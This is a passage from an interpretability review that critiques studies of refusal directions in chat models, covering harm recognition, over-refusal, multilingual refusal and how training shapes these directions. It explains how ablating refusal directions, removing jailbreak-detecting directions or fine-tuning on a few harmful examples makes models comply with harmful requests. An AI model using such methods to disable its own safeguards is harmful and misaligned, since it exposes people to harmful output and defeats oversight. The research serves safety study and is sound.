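To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders. For each set, they ranked latents by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Adding the average direction of the top ten latents usually caused refusals, as before. But in Llama, adding the average direction for crimes made the model refuse 98% of harmless prompts and only 59% of harmful ones, which is hard to reconcile with a single control over refusal.

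The team then compared the top 1,000 latents for each set, out of 16,384 at each layer. They found a large group of latents shared by all 11 sets and others specific to one or a few. Some of the more specific latents respond to requests for criminal help, for example, and others to requests for unsupported media. Several shared latents seem to have different meanings in different sets. One seems to represent harmful public messages in the combined data but unsupported media in the set about the model's abilities.

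The reported size of the core is too large to be correct. The paper reports 878 to 893 latents, depending on the layer, but the lists for two of the sets share only 787 latents at layer 9 and 731 at layer 31. A core common to all 11 sets can't be larger than the overlap between two of them. That overlap is still far above the 61 latents that two random lists would share on average, but part of it may come from the shared harmless prompts, and part from the length of the lists. If fewer than 1,000 latents distinguish the two groups of prompts, latents with tied scores fill the remaining places, and a fixed rule for breaking ties would put the same ones in every list.

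### Refusing because of an instruction

Wang and colleagues found that one direction is enough to control refusals of harmful requests. They also asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B harmless questions while instructing them to refuse everything. They call refusals of this kind "refusal in general contexts" and conclude that even five dimensions can't control them reliably.

To find directions for refusing harmful requests, they compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts. For general refusal, they paired each harmless question with one reply that refused and one that helped, then compared activations at the end of the reply. Ablating the resulting subspaces did not stop refusals in Llama. In Qwen, it changed some refusals but also made the output incoherent.

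The comparison therefore changes both the kind of refusal and the method of finding directions. An activation at the end of a finished reply may represent that the text contains an apology, which need not be what led the model to apologise. The results for Llama suggest that the method is the problem, because the general subspaces also failed to stop its refusals of ordinary harmful requests, although Wang's team had already shown that a single direction can do so. Failure with five dimensions is poor evidence that ordered refusals need more than five.

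The transfer test is more convincing. The subspaces that suppressed refusals of harmful requests had little effect on refusals the model had been ordered to make, so the model can apparently refuse on instruction without relying on its safety direction. To measure how many dimensions ordered refusals need, researchers could compare activations at the end of the prompt for the same questions with and without the order.

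### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the prompts more tightly. They wrote 213 groups of four similar prompts. In each group, one prompt is unanswerable, usually because it concerns something fictional or unverifiable, and another is unsafe. The other two are controls, one for each, which differ from their partners by a small edit and which the model should answer. Subtracting the model's activations on each control from those on its partner gives one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each that they had trained to refuse both unanswerable and unsafe prompts.

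At the layer where they agree most, the two directions have a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part along the line halfway between them, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a remainder with a length of 0.32 to 0.39. This isn't additional evidence of a common mechanism, because for unit vectors with cosine c the two lengths are always

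√((1 + c)/2) and √((1 − c)/2)

Even orthogonal directions would have a "common" part of length 0.71.

These cosines are much higher than most of those Joad's team found between safety and non-safety directions. Matching the prompts more closely probably removes irrelevant differences between them, and choosing the best layer also raises the cosines. But the matching may have made the two kinds of refusal themselves more alike. The topics include private data, malware and weapons, and the unanswerable prompts keep the form of the unsafe ones. A model might refuse to look up a fictional person's phone number partly because the request seems intrusive.

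Son and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate refusal prompts from their controls. Classifiers trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on a shared component. Alternatively, the knowledge classifiers may have learned to recognise unfamiliar names, which help identify unanswerable prompts but not unsafe ones.

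One proposal is that a model first commits to refusing and only later specifies why. The main evidence is that the two kinds of refusal separate sharply along a knowledge-specific direction in the last layers. In the final layer, the common direction favours words such as "sorry", while the difference between the directions separates words about availability from words about law and privacy. This is a plausible account of how the model words its reply, but weaker evidence about when it decides, because the classifiers already differ in early layers. The measurement also uses the full length of each shift, and activations usually grow longer with depth, so the same proportional difference would look larger near the output.

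Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of both kinds of control prompt, though the effect was small in Gemma. In one example from Son and colleagues, adding only the type-specific remainder changed the stated reason for refusing, much as in Joad's results. They caution that the remainder need not be an independent causal mechanism. The steering test didn't include ablation, so it can't show whether knowledge refusals depend on the safety direction.

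### Refusing harmless requests

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) argue in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that over-refusal has its own directions, rather than being the ordinary safety mechanism triggered by mistake. They compared Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of legitimate tasks, such as translating sensitive text or analysing its sentiment.

They counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance in the activations. Over-refusals needed substantially more components than refusals of harmful requests. The activations also clustered by task, with over-refused prompts close to answered prompts of the same task. They conclude from this that over-refusal occupies a higher-dimensional subspace and that its directions depend on the task.

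But variance measures how the prompts differ, whether or not the model uses those differences to decide whether to refuse. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate of an activation is above a threshold. Among refused prompts, that coordinate has a variance of 1, and four other coordinates, which record the task and topic, each have a variance of 10. The total variance is 41, so explaining 80% of it takes the four task and topic components, none of which affects refusal. Conversely, several directions along which activations hardly vary could each have a large causal effect on refusal.

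The ablation results suggest considerable causal overlap between over-refusal and refusal of harmful requests. Removing the direction for harmful requests lowered refusal of those requests from 65% to 20%, a relative drop of 69%, and over-refusal from 55% to 25%, a relative drop of 55%. Maskey and colleagues are right that this is a poor remedy for over-refusal, but the effect on over-refusal is too large for the two to be unrelated. Their alternative, which uses separate directions for each task, eliminated over-refusal but also lowered refusal of harmful requests to 30%.

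The contrast between the two kinds of refusal is also much weaker in other models. The team measured how well the single best direction summarises the directions for different tasks. In Llama it captured 80% for harmful requests and 47% for over-refusal, compared with 79% and 75% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and 74% and 67% in Gemma 3 4B. The cosine between the two kinds of direction also varies. Maskey and colleagues report 0.41 for Llama in their original data, 0.67 in a larger set of tasks, and 0.90 for Gemma 3. Joad's team, comparing harmless prompts labelled as refused with those labelled as answered, found about 0.10 in Gemma 2. Over-refusal is probably too varied to have a fixed relation to the safety direction.

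### Refusing in other languages

A single direction works well when requests differ only in language and the reason for refusing stays the same. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts into 13 other languages. They computed a difference-in-means direction from the English prompts, ablated it, and tested the models on 572 harmful requests per language. The models became far more likely to comply in every language.

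In the three models tested, ablating a direction from German, Chinese or Thai also brought compliance with harmful requests close to or above 90% in every language in which the models normally refuse reliably. The exception is Yoruba, in which the models complied with 57% to 83% of these requests before any intervention. Ablating the English direction still raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%. Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by showing that the directions for different languages are approximately parallel.

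This is strong evidence for the existence claim across languages, but it doesn't establish uniqueness, because a language could have further refusal directions of its own. The compliance figures for little-used languages may also be too high. A classifier judged only whether each reply, translated back into English, was a refusal, so it may have counted some useless replies as compliance.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues looked for additional directions in 18 languages and concluded that refusal across languages is "effectively one-dimensional". They fitted what they call refusal cones of up to five dimensions. Unlike Wollschläger, they recorded activations once and optimised the basis vectors on those recordings, without ablating or adding anything. Their objective is the margin d · b, the average gap between harmful and harmless activations along a direction b, where d is the difference-in-means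 vector for a given language.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the first direction had a margin of 9.7 in English and an average of 5.3 in other languages. The margins were 6.1 and 3.8 in Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, and 2.8 and 0.75 in Llama 3.1 8B. Outside English, the other four directions had margins near or below zero. In the languages with the least training data, even the first direction had a margin near zero, which the team attributes to the models not representing the requests as harmful.

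Much of this pattern follows from geometry. If the first vector points along d, every vector orthogonal to it has a margin of zero. If the other languages' difference vectors are roughly parallel to the English one, as Wang's team found, the orthogonal vectors must also have small margins in those languages. The first direction may also dominate because Ifebi and colleagues initialized it at the English refusal direction. The loss printed in their paper rewards the average margin, which would be highest if all five directions shared the gap equally.

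The fitted cones show that harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly along one direction that the languages share. We can't tell from the cones how many directions control refusal, because a direction with no margin can still control it, as the earlier toy models showed.

The study's measure of independence has a similar limitation. Ifebi and colleagues call it cross-lingual representational independence, but unlike Wollschläger's measure it involves no ablation. It is based on the correlation between two directions' margins across languages. If one direction has margins of 5, 4 and 3 in three languages and another has 10, 8 and 6, the correlation is 1, and they count as sharing a cross-lingual circuit. The four secondary directions had pairwise correlations between −0.2 and 0.2, so the team regards them as independent. But their margins are mostly close to zero, and two sets of 18 unrelated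 random numbers, one number per language, would typically have a correlation of about that size.

Some secondary directions behave differently for particular languages. In Aya, one has negative margins for Japanese and Korean, and in Qwen, another stands out for Arabic. Ablating these directions and comparing refusals in each language would show whether they affect refusal.

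## Is recognising harm separate from refusing?

Refusal directions can differ because the model refuses for different reasons or because the directions belong to successive stages of one process. A model might first recognise that a request is harmful and then use this information in a later layer or at a later token to prepare a refusal, and each stage could have its own direction.

Two orthogonal directions can both pass the usual ablation and addition tests even when they act in series, meaning that the first affects refusal only through the second. Two mechanisms in parallel could each produce a refusal without the other. As an example of directions in series, suppose an early layer sets the first coordinate of an activation to 5 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. A later layer adds the first coordinate to the second, and the model refuses if the second is above 3. Ablating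 either axis stops refusals, and adding 5 along either axis early enough makes the model refuse a harmless request.

Researchers can distinguish the two arrangements by suppressing the first direction while holding the second at its normal value. In the example, the second coordinate stays at 5 and the model still refuses. If the first direction affected refusal independently of the second, suppressing it would still have an effect.

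### Two variables in one comparison

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the difference in means reflects both harmfulness and what the model is about to do. Let h be the average change in the activation when a request is harmful, and r the average change when the model is going to refuse. If the two changes simply add up, the four possible cases have these averages, measured from the harmless requests that the model answers:

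| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | h + r | h |
| Harmless request | r | 0 |

Subtracting within a row isolates r, and subtracting within a column isolates h. Subtracting the bottom right cell from the top left one gives h + r. More generally, if the model refuses a share p of the harmful requests and a share q of the harmless ones, the difference in means is

d = h + (p − q) r

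With p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, d is h + 0.9r. If h and r are orthogonal and equally long, d has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with h and 0.67 with r, so it is an almost even blend of the two.

Examples for the other two cells are harder to find. Harmful requests that a model answers are often milder than those it refuses, and harmless requests that it refuses often contain alarming words. Llama 3 8B, for instance, declined to explain how to "strangle" options, a trading strategy. Subtracting one cell from another in the same row or column therefore doesn't hold everything else equal.

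### Two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate recognising harm from refusing in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the template tokens that follow it, both positions where the model has processed the whole request. When they deleted these template tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen 2. This suggests that the models form part of the refusal at the template tokens, although the unfamiliar format may also have disrupted the models.

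The team's harmfulness and refusal directions are both differences in means, mainly between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. The harmfulness direction is taken at the last request token and the refusal direction at the last template token. The team tested this distinction on harmful requests that the models answered and harmless requests that the models refused. At the last request token, these mostly resembled the requests that matched them in harmfulness. At the last template token, they mostly resembled the requests that matched them in whether the models refused.

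Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that classifies a request by whether its activations at the last request token are closer to the harmful or the harmless average. The table shows the percentage of requests it classified as harmful, calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Model | Harmful but answered | Harmless but refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3 | 21.5 |
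| Qwen 2 7B | 54.6 | 8.4 |

In every model, the detector tracks whether a request is harmful better than whether the model refuses it. Llama 2 answered many requests that it still represented as harmful. In the other two models, the detector missed over 40% of the harmful requests that the model answered, so the models may have answered some of them because they failed to recognise the harm. The detector's closer match to harmfulness may also partly reflect wording, because the harmless requests that the models refused came from XSTest, as did some of the answered requests used to compute the harmless average.

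Ifebi and colleagues found similar cases in languages with moderately little training data, such as Hindi and Swahili. Classifiers could identify harmful requests from the models' activations, even though the models often answered those requests.

### Asking the model about harm

Adding either of Zhao's directions can make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. In Llama 2, the two directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. This is weak evidence that they represent different variables, because a model could represent the same variable along different directions at different tokens.

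To distinguish the two directions' effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A direction that makes the model see a request as harmful should produce "Certainly" here, although it would normally produce a refusal, while one that only promotes refusing words should favour "No".

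The results fit this distinction. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests changed "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests generally left the answer at "No". Subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", and did not make the model label harmful requests as harmless.

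This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than promote refusing words, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction contains no information about harm. If the refusal direction made a request seem more harmful but also promoted the word "No", the two effects could cancel out. Zhao and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and acknowledge that models may also represent the two variables in interleaved ways.

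### Does the harm signal follow the model's own decision?

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested whether recognising harm is separate from refusing in 15 chat models. Their test uses prompts that exactly one of two models, A and B, refuses. If both models' harm scores reflect only how harmful a prompt looks, they will rank these prompts in the same way. Because B refuses exactly the prompts that A accepts, the better this ranking matches A's refusals, the worse it must match B's, by the same amount. If each model's scores reflect its own decision, both models' scores can match their own refusals.

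The team measured each match by the probability that a prompt the model refused scores higher than one it answered, then added the two probabilities and subtracted 1. A shared score gives 0 (for example, 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0). Each model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal gave 0.45. Zhao's score gave 0.04 at the last request token, where it is nearly independent of the model's own decision, and 0.23 at the last template token, where it is clearly related to that decision.

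Layer depth matters as well as token position. At the last template token, the score was nearly independent of the decision in roughly the first 40% of the layers, and the link grew stronger after that. The same token can therefore carry mostly information about harm in an early layer and mostly information about the coming refusal in a later one.

Mishra and colleagues also found that the harm signal is fragile. On requests reworded to look more or less harmful than they were, Zhao's detector ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one only 62% of the time. A classifier based on word frequencies, trained on more examples, did so 75% of the time. The signal at the last request token may therefore depend heavily on wording. Although the signal is separate from the decision to refuse, it is often too strong to say that it shows the model knows the request is harmful.

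### From harm to refusal

Recognising harm and refusing could be separate variables without one affecting the other, so to show an effect, researchers have to change one and observe the other. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) did this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. For each of seven categories of harm, they selected sparse-autoencoder latents that were close to the refusal direction and affected the first word of the reply. They treated the latents selected in all seven categories as refusal latents, and the rest as harm latents.

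They then reversed the harm latents, setting each to −3 times its normal activation. This reduced the activity of the refusal latents at the template tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Changing 100 times as many randomly chosen latents reduced it by only 5% and 19%. The harm latents therefore influence the refusal latents, although such large reversals may push activations outside their normal range.

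Another experiment comes closer to testing whether harm recognition acts through refusal. When Yeo and colleagues changed the harm latents but held the refusal latents at their normal values, Llama mostly continued to refuse, as expected if harm affects refusal only through the refusal latents. In Gemma, the harm latents had more effect, so part of the signal seems to bypass the refusal latents that the team selected. But it selected only seven in Gemma, and the signal may pass through other refusal latents that the search missed.

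The labels are also uncertain, because a latent is labelled by how many of the seven categories it matters in, not by what it represents. A latent that represents harm in general would matter in all seven and so be labelled a refusal latent.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced a similar chain through the model's components. In 18 chat models, harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart from the outputs of attention blocks, especially in early layers. MLPs, mostly in late layers, did more than attention blocks to make refusing words more likely than complying ones. Changing early attention outputs shifted the model's tendency to refuse. Restoring later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that shift, while restoring later attention outputs removed substantially less.

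The MLPs' contribution appears late partly because the measure converts each layer's activation into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. Early layers could contribute to refusal in a form this conversion doesn't detect. The restoration experiment is stronger evidence that the steps occur in series, since it shows that much of the early effect passes through the later outputs.

Other work supports the same division. According to Joad and colleagues, Zhang and Sun (2026) split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for refusing. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. Refusal may also depend on only a small part of the moral content a model represents. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model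 Knows* (2026) swapped dimensions of moral content between inputs to an OLMo model. As more dimensions were swapped, the effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what swapping a single harm dimension achieved.

### Recognising a question that has no answer

A model can also recognise a problem other than harm and fail to act on it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested 11 chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics and code questions that formal rules make unanswerable. Examples include the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined, and a line of Python that can only raise an error.

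A direction computed for each model separates unanswerable questions from similar answerable ones before the model begins its reply. It is the difference in means between the two groups after removing the 100 principal components along which answerable questions vary most. On new questions, an unanswerable one scored higher than an answerable one 94% of the time on average. Yet the models often gave unanswerable questions an ordinary answer and almost never refused outright.

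The cosine between this recognition direction and the safety-refusal direction averaged 0.087 and ranged from 0.02 to 0.13. When the principal components were not removed, the average was 0.24 and one cosine reached 0.78. Du and Hu attribute most of the difference to shared topic and format. The near-orthogonality therefore depends partly on which variation the researchers remove.

They argue that the two directions would be closely aligned if the models used the safety pathway for impossible questions, so the failure must lie in the route from recognition to refusal. That premise is too strong because a layer can read one direction and write along another, which means a low cosine doesn't show that two stages are disconnected. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction also has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction, although harm clearly leads to refusal.

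Du and Hu's steering results show that the recognition direction can affect behaviour. In Mistral 7B, adding it made the model treat answerable questions as invalid more often, by 33 percentage points in mathematics and 35 in code compared with a random direction. Subtracting it made the model answer more of the unanswerable questions that it would otherwise have flagged, by 38 and 44 points. The effects were less consistent in the three other models, and neither adding nor subtracting the direction worked on mathematics in Qwen 3 14B. In nearly all the cases that Du and Hu could measure, steering hardly increased explicit refusals such as "I cannot". Instead, the direction led to responses that identified the question as invalid.

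Du and Hu also compared the unanswerable questions that a model flagged to the ones it answered anyway. The direction between the two groups had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the recognition direction, so flagged questions tended to produce a stronger recognition signal. Some wrong answers may therefore come from weak recognition, even though the signal is present on average.

### Counting stages in series

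A harmfulness direction and a refusal direction are two variables, and intervening on either can change whether a model refuses. This is evidence against the uniqueness claim but not against the mechanism claim. The two directions are not independent causes, because the harmfulness direction affects refusal through the refusal direction.

However, a simple chain can't explain the representationally independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, because ablating the first stage of a chain must weaken the second. It can't explain their orthogonal pair either, because each direction affected the other.

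The difference-in-means direction may belong to either stage or blend the two. Arditi's procedure selects a direction from several template tokens and the first 80% of the layers, which span the transition that Mishra and colleagues observed. In Llama 3 8B, Joad and colleagues ablated directions taken from layer 12 of 32 and added directions taken from layer 16. These layers lie on either side of the transition. Two studies can therefore apply the same formula to the same model but intervene on different variables. Before counting their directions as separate mechanisms, researchers should test whether the earlier direction still affects refusal when the later one is held at its normal value.

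## How does training shape the number of refusal directions?

Refusal might depend on one or a few directions because of how language models represent concepts in general, or because of how developers train them to refuse. If training is the cause, different training examples could produce more or fewer directions. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's activations before and after each training stage.

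### Refusal before chat training

Base models are trained only to predict the next token in text, not to act as chat assistants, but they still refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models the 100 JailbreakBench requests, formatted as a conversation with an assistant. The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

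In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating the chat version's refusal direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals, and adding it made the base model refuse harmless requests. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism that already existed. In LLaMA 1 7B, however, ablating the direction hardly changed the base model's refusals, although it reduced refusals in the chat version. Chat training may have made this model newly dependent on one direction for refusal.

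LLaMA 1's training data dates from before the release of ChatGPT, while the other two models came later. Commenters on the post pointed out that newer base models may have learned from filtered or synthetic text, including examples of following instructions. That text could in effect have given them some refusal training. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Pythia 12B, a base model trained on an older public dataset, still refused 13% of harmful requests. One co-author guesses that apologies for being unable to help are common on the internet.

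Arditi and colleagues also found that, in base models, harmful prompts activate the corresponding chat model's refusal direction much more than harmless prompts do. They infer that safety training repurposes an existing direction. But that direction could represent harm in a base model without causing refusal, so the ablation results in Qwen and Gemma are better evidence.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the reverse transfer, from base to chat model. It compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's finished Instruct version and with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies). The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused after ablating a direction and the percentage of harmless requests refused after adding it.

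| Model and test | No intervention | Base direction | Fine-tuned direction | Instruct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ablation | 21 | 17 | not reported | not reported |
| Fine-tuned, ablation | 99 | 99 | 79 | not reported |
| Instruct, ablation | 98 | 95 | 36 | 1 |
| Base, addition | 1 | 59 | not reported | not reported |
| Fine-tuned, addition | 1 | 85 | 100 | not reported |
| Instruct, addition | 0 | 8 | 98 | 100 |

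The base direction has almost no effect on the Instruct model, and its cosine similarity with the other two directions is very low. Du and colleagues conclude that training changes the refusal direction but barely changes the direction that separates true from false statements. However, ablating the base direction barely reduced refusals even in the base model, so the experiment can't show that training replaced a direction the base model relied on.

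A difference in refusal rates doesn't explain the low cosine either. The earlier formula, d = h + (p − q)r, gives h + 0.20r for the base direction and h + 0.98r for the Instruct direction. If h and r were orthogonal, equally long and unchanged by training, the cosine between these directions would still be 0.84. Either training changed h or r, or the selection procedure chose directions from different layers or tokens.

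The fine-tuned model still refused 79% of harmful requests after its own direction was ablated, but ablating the same direction in the Instruct model cut refusals to 36%. Refusal may therefore depend more on one direction in later stages of training. However, these two models are not successive stages, because the fine-tuned one was trained on a different developer's dataset. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found a similar pattern in a true sequence, the published checkpoints of the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 1B. The base checkpoint refused little and had no working direction. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the harmful test prompts, but ablation removed many more refusals at the later checkpoints. The direction hardly changed between them. The stages differ in data, method and length, so the comparison can't show which of these made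 ablation more effective.

### A dominant direction and smaller ones

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for all the directions that safety training changes. They took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained it further to refuse jailbreaks, and recorded its activations on the training prompts before and after. At each layer, they found the matrix W and vector b that best predict the new activation x′ from the old one x:

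x′ ≈ Wx + b

If training changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is. W − I therefore describes how the shift depends on the prompt. Singular value decomposition splits it into orthogonal input directions v, orthogonal output directions u and strengths σ, in decreasing order:

(W − I)x = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

The larger an activation's component along v₁, the more training shifts it along u₁. Pan and colleagues study the input directions, so they find the features that determine the shift, which may differ from the directions in which activations move.

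The effective rank is the number of directions needed to account for a chosen share of the total squared strength. If two directions have strengths of 2 and 0.5, the squares are 4 and 0.25, so the first direction, v₁, accounts for 94% of the total. The effective rank is then 1 at a threshold of 90% and 2 at a threshold of 95%.

Pan's team trained one version of the model to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained another with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer refusals to answers for harmful prompts and the reverse for harmless ones. In the labeling version, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. In the DPO version, it kept rising through the last layer. The team suspects that DPO leads to more varied outputs, which seems likely because a model that only has to choose between two labels needs just one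 direction at the output. Both versions started from the same model, so the difference is good evidence that the number of directions depends partly on what the model learns to write.

In the model trained on labels, the strongest direction, which the team calls dominant, predicted refusals in later layers about as well as the difference-in-means direction. Removing the dominant direction at layer 25 eliminated the model's refusals. Weaker directions at layer 14 respond to features of particular jailbreaks, such as hypothetical stories and role-play. When the team removed one that responds to the style of an automated jailbreak method, the model lost its ability to refuse that jailbreak but still refused others.

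To measure how these directions affect the dominant one, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output into one share per input. For example, if the output is 3a − b, with a = 2 and b = 1, a contributes 6 and b contributes −1, which add up to the output of 5. In the team's analysis, the output is the squared length of the activation along the dominant direction of layer 25, and the inputs are the components along directions at layer 14. Directions with a positive share promote the dominant one, and those with a negative share suppress it.

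| Direction at layer 14 | What it responds to | Relevance to the dominant direction of layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dominant) | Harmful subjects | 0.517 |
| 2 | Hypothetical or fictional stories | −0.108 |
| 5 | Mentions of ChatGPT, common in role-play jailbreaks | 0.094 |
| 6 | The style of one automated jailbreak | 0.086 |

A hypothetical story therefore weakens the signal for refusal. Role-play and the automated style strengthen it, presumably because the model learned in training to treat them as signs of a jailbreak. These results are evidence for several directions, but not for several equal mechanisms. The dominant direction at layer 14 has almost five times the relevance of any of the smaller ones in the table, and the smaller ones seem to work like detectors that affect refusal through the dominant direction at layer 25.

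The relevance scores are only estimates of influence, and squaring the component discards its sign. The team also suppressed most of the smaller directions together, and refusals fell. But the component along the dominant direction moved away from its value on harmless prompts, when it should have moved towards that value if the smaller directions mainly promoted the dominant one. The model may have stopped refusing partly because its activations became abnormal, although its predictions on ordinary text got only slightly worse.

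The smaller directions are also uncertain. W has 4,096 × 4,096 coefficients and the training set had only 2,600 prompts, so many matrices fit the data equally well. The starting model already refused plainly harmful requests, so the experiment measures what extra training against jailbreaks added, not how the model first learned to refuse.

### Repetitive openings

Labunets proposes that refusal is concentrated because the refusals in training data often begin with the same words. Suppose that the model is learning to open a refusal with token r. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

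g = −w_r + Σ p(t) w_t, summed over all tokens t

where w_t is the vector the model uses to score token t, and p(t) is the token's current probability. Training moves the activation against this gradient, and so towards w_r. If every refusal opens with "I", the gradients for fraud, violence and every other kind of harm share the same term, −w_r. They all push in similar directions unless the second term varies a lot.

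Labunets measures this concentration by the stable rank. For a matrix M with one row m_i per prompt, it is the total squared length of the rows divided by the most that lies along any one direction:

sr(M) = Σ |m_i|² / max Σ (m_i · v)², over all unit vectors v

A matrix with four rows equal to (1, 0) has a stable rank of 4/4 = 1. Changing one row to (0, 1) raises the stable rank to 4/3, and changing two raises it to 4/2 = 2. The ordinary rank is 2 in both mixed cases, because it counts a direction fully even if only one row points along it.

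The stable rank of the openings in a list of refusals is the number of refusals divided by the number that start with the most common opening. For 80 refusals, it is 1 if they all open with the same token, 1.33 if 60 of them do, and 16 if they are spread evenly over 16 openings.

Labunets took the finished OLMo model's activation on each of 60 harmful prompts and subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts. The resulting vectors had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. Labunets then took one tiny training step per prompt, towards the first token of a refusal, and measured how the activations changed. The changes had a similar stable rank and on average pointed partly along the refusal direction, while the changes from steps towards other replies pointed the opposite way. This shows that refusal training pushes activations along the existing direction, but it is weaker evidence that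 such steps created the direction, because the model had already finished training.

Like the variance of over-refused prompts, stable rank doesn't measure causal effects, as Labunets acknowledges. If every harmful prompt differs from the harmless average by 3 along a shared direction, and varies independently by 1 or −1 along each of ten other directions, the stable rank is only about (9 + 10)/9, or 2.1. Any of the 11 directions might still affect refusal.

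In the most direct test, Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. At the earliest checkpoint where each copy refused at least 60% of the questions, copies trained with more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablating the difference in means removed fewer of their refusals. Over the course of training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16, a difference of 7 questions out of 40.

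This experiment shows that varied openings can make refusal less dependent on one direction, at least in a model with a billion parameters. It can't show that repetitive openings are why Arditi's team found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models, some of them 70 times as large. The copies also started from a model that already had a refusal direction. Labunets ablated only one direction at a time, so ablating three together might still remove the refusals that remained.

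The explanation fits the differences between base models. Ablating a direction worked in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, which may have seen chatbots' stock refusals, but not in LLaMA 1, which could hardly have seen them. With so few models, though, the pattern could easily have another cause, such as LLaMA 1's weaker general ability.

### Different training methods

The training method also affects the refusal direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B each in three ways: on example replies, on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe, and on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In all three models, each method produced a different refusal direction. The directions from example replies and preference pairs were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning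 replies.

In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle or later layers after training on example replies or preference pairs. After training with reasoning, it rose only gradually through the network. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning spreads refusal over more layers. Alternatively, when a model is trained to reason first, whether it will refuse may not yet be determined at the end of the prompt, since its reply begins with reasoning either way. The preference pairs also came from a different mix of prompts, so it is fairer to compare training with reasoning to training on example replies.

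The experiment shows that, in three models of similar size, the direction's position and strength depend on training. It doesn't show how many directions there are, because the team computed only one per layer. To test whether training changes the number, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same requests, with either uniform or varied refusals, and search each copy for refusal cones. If varied refusals consistently led to larger cones, the number would depend on the training data.

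### Refusal cones during later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for new tasks, which can weaken its refusals. *RefusalGuard* describes what happens to a refusal cone in Llama 3.1 8B when the model learns from just ten harmful examples. The researchers found a cone in the original model and tracked how strongly harmful prompts activate the subspace it spans. They also searched for a new cone at later checkpoints and measured how far its subspace had moved:

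drift = 1 − (cos θ₁ + … + cos θ_k)/k

Here k is the number of dimensions, and the angles θ are measured between the best-matching directions of the two subspaces. The drift is 0 if the subspaces are the same and 1 if they are completely orthogonal. If two planes share one direction and are otherwise at right angles, the drift is 0.5.

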